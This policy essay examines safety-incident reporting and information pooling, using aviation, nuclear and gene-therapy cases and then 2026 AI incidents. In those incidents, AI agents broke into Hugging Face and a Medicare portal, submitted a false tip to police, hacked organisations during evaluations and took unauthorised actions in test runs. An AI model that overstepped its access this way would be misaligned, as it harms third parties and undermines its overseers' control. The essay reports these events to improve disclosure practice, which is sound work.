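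Still, the case is strong evidence that others could have used the warning. Airlines flew the same approach under the same controllers, and avoiding the danger required no new equipment. About half an hour before the crash, the pilot of another flight received a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum altitude, and landed safely. A short notice telling TWA's crews to ask the same question might have prevented the crash.

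### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, so coolant kept escaping. The reactor was running at low power, the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the core was not damaged. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, gives his account in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The editor writes in a note to the account that the event started almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island.

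That accident happened in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). Again the plant lost its feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. Because of a misleading instrument reading, the operators thought the cooling system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

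Before the accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with B&W reactors, but the company had not told its customers about these failures or stressed them in its training. Its engineers had also analysed the Davis-Besse event. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer, Bert Dunn, warned that operators needed more precise instructions about when they could safely cut back the emergency supply. Another department raised a technical objection that nobody resolved, and the plants received no new instructions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also knew about Davis-Besse and had similar trouble passing safety information between parts of the organisation.

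After the accident, newspapers reported that B&W's analyses might have prevented it, or made it much less serious, if operators had received them in time. An internal NRC memorandum, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, discusses this claim. The claim is reasonable because operators needed to know only that the valve could stick and that the instrument could then mislead them. Since the plants had reactors of related design, the same advice would have applied with little change.

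B&W already had nine cases, so unlike the airlines in 1974, it did not need anyone else's reports to see a pattern. The warning got lost between its own departments. A platform might have helped by letting Davis-Besse's operators warn Three Mile Island's directly. But if the platform had depended on B&W to write the notice, the outcome could well have been the same.

In both cases, the people who needed the warning used nearly the same procedures or equipment as those who had it, which is often not true of new technologies. If an AI company reports how an agent got out of a test environment, a rival whose model differs in design and training may still be able to use the report, since it can check its own environment for the same opening. But a fix that depends on the details of the first company's training may be useless to the rival.

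### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The jet was landing on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a charted path, Route 4. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore had only about 75 feet of vertical clearance from an airplane on that approach. A year after the collision, the NTSB approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and its chairwoman said the conditions for the tragedy had existed long before that night, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

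In testimony to Congress, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the chairwoman presented the report's full analysis. It shows how many records of close encounters already existed:

- Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year.
- One automatic system counted an average of 390 encounters a month, from October 2021 to December 2024, in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically.
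- Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet on the two helicopter routes nearest the airport, of which 348 were within 500 feet.
- Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment ordered pilots to climb or descend about 15 times a month within ten miles of the airport.

FLYING's article on the NTSB's preliminary findings puts the automatic system's total at more than 15,000. It also lists 85 encounters at extremely close range, which is a different count from the 85 pilot reports.

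Thousands of close encounters preceded one collision, so a precursor predicts little on its own. The reporting rate of one in five used in the calculation above does not seem especially pessimistic. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year, while the collision-avoidance equipment issued about 180 orders, although helicopters did not cause all of them.

The reports and measurements were already in shared systems. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, had access to nearly all of them, and its officials admitted at the hearing that they had missed the signs. Its automatic system flagged 874 operations in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes a few months after the collision. Reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions. They judged each case separately, mostly by whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look up the voluntary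 reports about the same area.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years and recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The agency refused because, under its charting rules, "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground. The FAA removed that section of Route 4 from the charts in March 2025, six weeks after the collision.

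The NTSB partly blamed limited access to safety data. The airline that flew the jet took part in a national scheme for pooling such data, but it could not see the measurements of distance between aircraft. The Army did not take part in the scheme or ask the FAA for data, and its safety manager knew of no reports from Army pilots of near mid-air collisions in the area. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners' cockpits. When one operator learned of this, it changed its procedures. This is only a small piece of evidence, but it is what advocates of pooling predict.

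However, lack of access does not excuse the Air Traffic Organization. The NTSB found that the organization had many opportunities to identify the risk but failed to do so in its analysis. It was also in an awkward position to receive the reports, because it ran the traffic they were about. Acting on them could have meant fewer flights or the loss of a helicopter route, and controllers were already under pressure to fit in all the traffic.

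### How people read a near miss

Long experience of near misses can fail to alarm people, partly because each one ends well. The NTSB concluded that controllers and helicopter crews near Reagan National had drifted into looser habits because they had relied for so long on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. An Army instructor, for example, said he sometimes reported having an airplane in sight before he had seen it, if he knew it was far away.

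Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this effect experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people, including some NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, succeeded only by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on in dangerous weather. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk.

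*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), which they later wrote with Matthew Cronin, found that people who learned that a hurricane had spared a house tended to take fewer precautions, but took more if the description made clear how nearly the damage had occurred. These were hypothetical choices by individuals, and an organisation with trained analysts may do better. Still, the finding can help people word incident reports. Readers told that "the filter stopped the agent" may trust the filter, while readers told that "the agent was one step from the open internet" may look more closely, even though both descriptions can be accurate for the same event.

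Studies of real airlines support the same conclusion. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined American carriers from 1983 to 1997. It found that airlines with a narrow range of operations learned most from their own accidents and incidents when the causes were varied, while those with a broad range learned more from the experience of others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

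This is limited evidence that companies can learn from one another. Accidents get a public investigation and often lead to new rules, so an airline that improves after a rival's crash may only be complying with those rules. And a pool should be most valuable for the near misses that airlines failed to learn from, since an obvious danger is likely to get attention anyway.

### When pooling is likely to work

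The premise about numbers holds under three checkable conditions: developers' systems must share the fault, each developer must expect to see it less than about once, and developers must report a good part of what they see. A pool of five companies that each disclose only their worst cases would fail the last condition. It could still pass on a lesson that one company has already worked out, because that requires only one report and no statistical pattern. The October 1974 incident was valuable in this way.

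Others can use the lesson from an incident mainly when their systems are similar and the report is specific. The Dulles and Davis-Besse cases meet both conditions unusually well. For AI, the most useful reports to share are probably those about faults in the equipment around a model, such as a test environment with an unintended route to the internet, because a competitor can look for the same fault without knowing how the reporting company trained its model.

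The weakest of the four premises is that recipients act on reports. TWA's 1970 letter, Dunn's warning at B&W and the controllers' proposals after 2013 all reached someone who could have done more. Collecting more reports would not have solved that problem and might have given the recipients more to sort through. It would have helped to have a named person with the time to analyse the reports, the authority to change something, and an obligation to explain any refusal to act.

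Sending the information to more than one recipient would also have helped. The NTSB recommended that the FAA notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data are still available, instead of leaving helicopter operators to find out months or years later, if at all. It also asked for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such events, so that an airline or the Army could see the danger even if the FAA's reviewers missed it.

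## How early a report should come

The same question of timing arose with AI in the autumn of 2026, when governments and companies argued about how soon a developer should speak up after its agent has entered someone else's system. "Early" can mean several things in that argument, because a report can stall at any of six points:

1. between the event and its detection, when someone notices that something is wrong;
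2. between detection and confirmation, when someone establishes what the technology did and to whom;
3. between confirmation and notice to the people affected;
4. between confirmation and notice to the authorities;
5. between confirmation and a warning to other developers;
6. between confirmation and a public account.

The last four clocks start at the same moment and can end in any order. People who complain about delay often treat several of them as one. Hoefer counts at least three in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

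### The AI incidents of 2026

The table gives the main dates for six cases. A dash means that the sources named below give no date for that step, and "operator" means the organisation that was running the agent.

| Case | Event | Operator recognised it | Notice to those affected | First public account | Longest known interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found it first | 16 July | Warning signs to recognition, at least 23 days |
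| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Event to detection, up to 54 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Event to detection, 72 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | About 23 July | — | 30 July | Event to detection, up to about three months |
| Google's Gemini test | May | — | — | About September | About four months in all |
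| UK AI Security Institute's runs | Late July | By 4 August | — | 4 August | About a week in all |

The Philadelphia case is the simplest. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a police website about unsolved murders, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, which the police confirmed in a statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Detection took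 72 of the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's report to the police.

The Medicare case is the best documented because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the dates. Early on 19 June (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company's security team had documented the event by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September.

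OpenAI could have shortened that second delay, which mattered more than the nine days in Philadelphia. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, so for about a month OpenAI knew of a flaw in a running government system that the system's operators didn't know about. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Some of the delay was on the receiving side. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the impact low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. The agency had not contacted the institute when a minister's aide asked about it that day.

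If a law had required notice within three days of recognition, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the breach. The Philadelphia police would have heard on 1 October, 75 days after the tip. A shorter deadline would have helped in Australia but made little difference in Philadelphia. It could also make detection worse, since the deadline never begins for a company that doesn't search its logs.

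Anthropic's evaluations follow the same pattern. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The events went back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The detection date in the table is inferred from a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. His office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, a company involved in the evaluations, had observed anomalous activity before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If nobody was, the logs could have held the evidence for months without anyone noticing it.

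### Hugging Face, where the victim knew first

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intruder itself and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI's staff, OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether it had been affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised only then that it was looking at the same incident. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports a gap of roughly ten days between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation.

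OpenAI's longest delay began before the attack. A monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

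No duty to notify victims would have applied on 27 June, because Hugging Face was not yet a victim. OpenAI lacked a rule that made it hard to dismiss the alert. The US agencies' definition of a control incident might have supplied one, since it requires no outside victim, but they did not publish it until October. The outside review doesn't settle why the staff let the evaluation continue, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

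The Hugging Face disclosures seem to have sped up detection elsewhere. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review prompted by the July incident. The date in the letter to Anthropic falls two days after OpenAI's first public statement, which suggests but does not prove that the statement prompted Anthropic's search. The public account therefore probably also served as the warning to other developers.

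The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was the quickest to report. On 4 August it reported that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real projects and people across 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. It found no resulting harm. The comparison somewhat favours the institute, because 122 recent runs are far easier to check than a large company's archive.

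The evidence on Google is the weakest. The Mitiga executive writes in TechRadar that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. His firm sells security services, and the total alone doesn't show whether the delay was in noticing the breach or disclosing it.

### Finding an incident in old records

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that the retrospective review involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*). The Australian coverage quotes OpenAI as describing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A search on that scale can find forgotten events, but only if the logs survive, and it doesn't directly measure what the AI filter missed.

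Watching the agents as they worked would have taken less effort. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI (2026) says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. The company had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. Blocking actions would spoil such a test, but a safeguard that only alerts a person with the authority to stop the run need not.

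Participants in NIST's May workshop expected AI incidents to be hard to investigate. The agency published their findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. Ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss an agent's unauthorised actions, according to ExecutiveGov, so participants also asked for records of the model's reasoning. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. A model provider or cloud company may hold the evidence, and participants wanted contracts to require preservation of evidence and notice of incidents. One speaker argues in a workshop abstract (NIST, 2026) that responders must arrange for logs of prompts and baselines of normal behaviour before an incident occurs.

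MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between saving prompts, outputs and tool-use records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans further work on logging but has set no deadlines. These findings are opinions from people in the field rather than measurements, although the question about who reviewed Anthropic's logs suggests that divided responsibility, at least, is a real problem.

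Affected organisations need records too, or they have to take the developer's word for what happened. Services Australia used its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days could not have done this, because the notice came after 83 days. US civilian agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Logs kept that long would have covered every interval in the table. CISA also warns that logs are of little use in an investigation if their timestamps are unreliable or they have been reduced to summaries.

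### Immediate notice or a confident one

On 13 October Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the large AI companies to be immediately transparent about incidents. "We need to know something when it happens," he said, "in real time" (The Straits Times, *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*, 2026). He also wanted to know exactly what had happened, and asked for information "of a certain quality". The White House's Super Intelligence Force had similarly demanded immediate disclosure that month.

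Lehane replied two days later that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that it has identified something. He offered no timeline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He said some governments want "a really deep analysis" first, while others "just want to know as soon as we know".

Lehane has a point, since speed and completeness do conflict, but the Medicare case gives his standard little support. OpenAI had identified the breach in August, yet the agency heard nothing for about four weeks. Lehane acknowledged that the company should have been much faster. Under his standard, the developer alone decides when it is "confident". A published deadline can have the same weakness. In September an Australian official passed on news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those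 needing a minor investigation within twelve. If OpenAI also decides when an incident is ready, it controls when the countdown begins.

Shanmugam's demand is difficult to meet because nobody can give an exact account in real time, and a developer that tries will either guess or wait. He partly allowed for this when he asked for what companies know "to the extent that they know", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*. That phrase suggests a compromise in which developers send a first notice immediately without claiming that it is complete.

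The two sides disagree less about who should decide. OpenAI supports rules set by law. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. But affected organisations don't always want quick disclosure. Before the Medicare breach became public, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent.

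### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting eases the conflict by collecting different information at different times. The first stage is a short notice with enough detail for the affected organisation to protect itself. A factual report follows once someone has read the logs, and an account of causes and remedies comes last.

Hugging Face's handling of the July breach is a good example of reporting before an investigation is finished. In its notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and it did not know which model was behind the attack. It advised users to replace their access tokens and had reported the matter to law enforcement. On 27 July it published a detailed reconstruction. According to Dubach, in *The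 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it later corrected how long the campaign had lasted, and on 30 July it corrected what it had said about the part other organisations played. If Hugging Face had waited for OpenAI's technical report, which came out on 26 August, its users would have gone on using possibly compromised tokens for almost six more weeks.

The same incident shows why causes belong in the last stage. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary, but also wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and that they had broken in to get the solutions. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The right fix depends on which account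 is correct. The Eurasia Review article sensibly recommends that reports separate observed behaviour from theories about what an agent intended.

To see what each stage could contain, imagine that a developer's monitor flags an agent on a research task for contacting a hospital's appointment server. Within hours, the developer could send the hospital this:

> Between 02:10 and 03:25 UTC today, an AI agent we were testing sent about 40 requests to your appointment server. We have stopped it. We do not yet know whether it read or changed anything. The requests came from the two addresses below. Please keep your logs from midnight onwards. Our security staff will answer this number at any hour.

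The notice does not include a cause or a damage estimate. The sentence about logs may be the most urgent, since the hospital might otherwise delete them on schedule.

A week later, the developer sends the hospital and the relevant authority a factual report. It describes the agent's task, the tools it had and the limit it crossed, with a timeline and supporting log entries. If the server refused 38 of the 40 requests and answered the other two with public opening hours, the developer would state this in the report and lower the severity.

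After two months, the developer explains the cause, such as an error in the list of websites that the agent could reach. It describes the repair, the test that showed the repair worked and the conditions under which it let agents run again. Other developers also get this report, while the public gets a summary without the details that would help an attacker. If the error looks common, the developer should warn its competitors on the day it discovers the error and explain it fully later.

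Staged reporting can fail if the later reports never arrive. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the long account from Hugging Face, the victim, with the short one from OpenAI, the developer. If the first notice gave a date for the next report, a missing report would at least be obvious.

### What a false alarm costs

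In the example, the hospital's engineers may have spent a day investigating two requests for opening hours. The early notice was still right if a real intrusion looked likely enough when the developer sent it.

Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is correct, *B* the benefit of early notice if it is, and *C* the harm a false alarm causes. Sending the notice is worthwhile on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a false alarm takes up one day of the hospital's work and early notice of a real intrusion saves twenty, the developer should send the notice once the probability passes 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If "confident" means 90 percent sure, waiting for confidence makes sense only if a false alarm causes nine times as much harm as a timely warning prevents.

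For a private notice to one organisation, that seems unlikely. But false alarms do more harm as they accumulate. If developers sent notices at 5 percent, up to 19 in 20 could be false alarms, and the people who read them would learn to put them aside. Services Australia needed a day and a half to find a single genuine email in its public inbox, and several more days to confirm the flaw. The benefit also varies. An hour's warning would have done little for the Philadelphia police, whose filter had already stopped the tip, but it would have greatly helped an agency with an open flaw in its portal.

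A public false alarm does more harm than a private one because it can damage an organisation that did nothing wrong, and a correction may not reach everyone who read the original. Hugging Face had to clarify on 30 July that the people who maintain the test OpenAI was using had taken no part in OpenAI's deployment of it. The threshold for reporting should therefore be low for the organisation that may have an intruder, higher for an authority that receives notices from every developer, and highest for the public. An official who asks for everything immediately and a company that waits until it is confident both apply one threshold to all three audiences.

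## Why developers hold reports back

An early report mostly benefits other people, while the developer who sends it bears most of the downsides. That alone can explain why developers hold many reports back, even in an industry where every company would like fewer accidents.

### Five developers and one report

Suppose five developers have each had one incident that the others don't know about. A developer that reports its incident loses 5 units of value through legal fees, lost sales and the help it gives to competitors. The four rivals gain 3 units each, because they can fix the same fault before it causes trouble. Their combined gain is 12, so one report leaves the group 7 better off. If all five report, each developer loses 5 and gains 12 from the others' reports, which leaves each of them 7 better off.

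But each developer decides for itself, and its own report brings it nothing. Its payoff is 3 for every report it receives, minus 5 if it sends one:

| Rivals that report | Payoff if it reports | Payoff if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 |

In every row, a developer gets 5 more by staying silent, even if it is certain that all its rivals will report. If all five developers reason this way, nobody reports and each gets 0 instead of 7. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it would help to explain why voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials drew so few companies.

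Reducing what a sender loses by reporting changes its decision only if the loss falls below what it gains. The example sets that gain at zero, so even if the loss falls from 5 to 1, silence is still better by 1. In practice a sender may gain something, for instance if a rival's engineers recognise the fault and know how to fix it. If that gain is worth 2, cutting the loss to 1 changes the decision, but cutting it to 3 does not.

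Reciprocal membership instead penalizes developers who withhold reports. If a club of five passes reports only to members who contribute their own, a developer who leaves saves 5 but loses 12. In a club of *m* members, each member's net benefit is 3 × (*m* − 1) − 5. This is −2 with two members and 1 with three, so the club needs at least three members for anyone to benefit.

A club's members cannot see what another member leaves out, so a developer could send a trivial report that has no downside for itself and helps nobody, and still collect 12. If the club permanently expels anyone it catches doing this, and a developer values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's, honest membership is worth 7 / (1 − 0.9), or 70. Cheating is worth 12 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − *q*)), where *q* is the chance that the club catches the cheat in any one year. Honesty is worth more when *q* is above about 8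 percent. The chance of discovering an incident recorded only in a company's internal logs may be lower than that, and the other members may not want to expel a large company whose reports they need.

A law can also apply to developers who would never join a club. Like the club, though, the authority enforcing it can punish only the withheld reports it discovers. If it discovers one in ten, the fine has to be more than 50 to outweigh a saving of 5.

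The example counts only the five companies. The public would also benefit from the reports, so withholding them wastes more than the example shows, but that benefit doesn't make any developer more willing to share. The example also treats the whole cost of 5 as a loss, although part of it may only move money from one party to another. If 3 of the 5 is compensation that the sender pays to people it injured, those people gain what the sender loses, and society as a whole is only 2 worse off.

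### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

Gene therapy treats disease by delivering genetic material into a patient's cells, often inside a disabled virus called a vector. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a partial deficiency of a liver enzyme. According to Steinbrook, a low-protein diet and drugs could make the condition less dangerous, but they were hard to keep up and only partly effective. In September 1999, Gelsinger died in a University of Pennsylvania trial that used an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause respiratory disease, as its vector. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) describes his death as presumably the first directly related to gene transfer in ten years of clinical work.

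The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research in the United States. Since 1990 it had required researchers at the institutions it supported to report every serious adverse event immediately, whether or not they thought the therapy had caused the event. Such events include deaths, life-threatening reactions and hospital stays. The Pennsylvania researchers reported Gelsinger's death at once, according to Senate testimony by Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office responsible. Her office then asked every registered researcher who used an adenoviral vector for safety data. A quarter of the 372 trials on the NIH's register used these vectors. The replies showed that many researchers had been under-reporting serious adverse events.

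Patterson's written statement to the Senate included no count, but press reports give figures from the NIH. According to *GENE THERAPY*, a news digest from California Healthline, the late reports described 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which the NIH had never seen. The NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*. Officials said they had "no explanation" for the missing reports, California Healthline reported.

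Many of the patients in these totals were already gravely ill, and Patterson said that the events her office knew about came mostly from the underlying disease, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of the vectors such as fever. The totals are therefore not a count of people injured by gene therapy. They also don't show that any missing report contained a warning that would have saved Gelsinger, but the NIH had lost the chance to look for one. Each trial was small, and Patterson told the agency's advisory committee that December that pooling the data might reveal patterns. In NIH's *Minutes of Symposium and Meeting* (1999), she lists the vector type, the dose, the route into the body and the patient's condition among the factors that could affect safety.

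The trouble arose partly because researchers answered to two agencies with opposite rules on secrecy. The FDA, which could stop a trial, had to keep information about experimental products confidential, while the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed safety reports in public. A company that reported only to the FDA therefore told the agency with the most power but left other researchers and their patients uninformed.

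Some companies and researchers sent the NIH reports but labelled them confidential. The committee had discussed this practice in early September, shortly before Gelsinger died. That November, the NIH complained in a notice, quoted in *NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies*, that the labels prevented the committee from reviewing the cases. The same month, BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) described newspaper disclosures that at least six deaths of gene-therapy patients had never been reported to the NIH, and that one researcher had asked officials to treat a reported death as confidential.

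The committee answered that nobody should designate adverse event reports as confidential, "either in whole or in part". The NIH proposed a rule along these lines in the Federal Register (2000), and most of the 38 people and organisations that commented were in favour. Two industry associations, four companies and two patient groups objected to the NIH receiving raw data at all, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2001). They argued on commercial grounds that a competitor might infer from a safety report how far a trial had progressed, how much of the product reached its target and how the effect changed with the dose, and might use this to design a better trial of its own. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, had offered a compromise in which companies would voluntarily send the NIH the reports they already gave the FDA if the NIH protected their trade secrets.

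The final rules of November 2001 were a compromise between the two sides. The NIH would judge each claim of confidentiality separately, and would not publish a genuine trade secret without its owner's consent. Researchers had to report an event quickly only if it was serious, unexpected and possibly due to the therapy. According to NIH guidance for its own researchers, they had 15 days, or seven if the event was fatal or life-threatening. Other events went into an annual summary. A new Gene Transfer Safety Assessment Board would study reports from all the trials in closed session and present the combined results in public.

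The new system probably did more with the reports it received, but it narrowed the duty to report. Under the 1990 rule, researchers had to report a puzzling death even if they blamed the patient's disease. After 2001 they could leave such a death for the annual summary. If they were wrong about the cause, researchers on other trials might not hear of it for months. Some members of the NIH's working group had raised this problem in 2000, because they doubted that researchers in such a new field could tell which events the therapy had caused.

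### Pauses and hasty rules

A developer may reasonably fear that an early report will stop its work before anyone knows whether the work caused the harm. The report may stop other people's work too. The NIH's working group advised that after a death it could be appropriate to halt similar trials until investigators had ruled out a connection. If the therapy did not cause the death, patients will have waited unnecessarily, and the team's prompt report will have delayed its own work and its colleagues' work.

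After Gelsinger's death, the field avoided a general halt. Experts reviewed more than 70 trials of adenoviral vectors, with over 1,200 participants, and recommended that the research continue with greater caution. But the FDA suspended the Pennsylvania institute's human research in January 2000, and the university eventually closed the programme, according to the Science History Institute. By then, the FDA's investigation had suggested that the team had broken safety rules and been slow to report earlier problems with the study. The harshest penalty therefore seems to have had more to do with what the researchers had failed to report than with their prompt report of the death.

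New rules are a more lasting worry for developers than a pause. A rule written after a single early event may rest on a misunderstanding of that event. If regulators had based rules on AECL's first theory of the Hamilton overdose, they would have required better switches for radiotherapy machines and not addressed the software. Rules about reporting can have the same fault. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping disclosure mandates can backfire by producing information that is not very useful.

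Withholding reports can, however, make hasty rules more likely, because regulators who hear about one frightening case and none of the ordinary ones have little to compare it with. More data can also lead to looser rules. The NIH relaxed its restrictions on genetic engineering several times between 1979 and 1983 as researchers learned that the risks were lower than they had feared. In 1995, after some 1,000 patients had taken part in gene-therapy trials worldwide, it exempted trials that raised no new issues from full review by its committee. The NIH could revise these guidelines by publishing a notice, but a legislature may not revisit a statute for decades, so developers have more reason to worry about statutes.

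### Evidence for a lawsuit

An early report contains guesses about the cause, and a lawyer can later present a guess as an admission. A report of a near miss may be more damaging than a report of an injury, because it shows that the company knew about the danger before anyone was hurt. Companies cannot count on keeping such documents private. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an investigator's report on a large data breach, even though the bank argued that its lawyers had commissioned the work.

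Fear of lawsuits affects what people write down as well as what they share. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators, and found that lawyers often tell the investigators of a breach not to write a report. The company's own engineers may then never get a full account, and the company has no report to send to a rival even if it later wants to.

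Still, injured people need evidence, and the prospect of paying them gives a company a reason to be careful. For them, a rule that kept every incident report out of court could be worse than silence, since it might shield facts they would otherwise have obtained. A company that stays silent also takes a legal risk. If the next victim's lawyers find an unsent warning in its files, they have a stronger case than if the company had sent it. The risk of reporting depends on the wording, since a first notice with no theory of the cause gives a plaintiff much less to use. Legal protection for the sender can reduce the risk further.

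### Trade secrets and attackers

An incident report from an AI developer could reveal how it trains its models, which tools it gives them or what an unreleased model can do. The objections to the NIH's rules show that this concern can be genuine even for safety data. The NIH accepted that the details of a company's manufacturing process were secret, but not that an injury was secret just because it happened in a commercial trial. An AI developer can make a similar distinction by reporting that its test environment had an open route to the internet without saying how it trained the agent that found it. Some companies labelled the entire report proprietary, which Patterson described as a way of circumventing public access.

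The argument for keeping a vulnerability secret until it is fixed is stronger, because outsiders are the ones harmed if a company discloses it sooner. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare breach when its security team documented them in August, it would have exposed a flaw that Services Australia had not yet repaired.

Even private sharing carries some risk of a leak, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five recipients and 33 percent with twenty. This is a good reason to give the technical details only to those who can use them to fix something, including the owner of the flawed system.

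### Competition law

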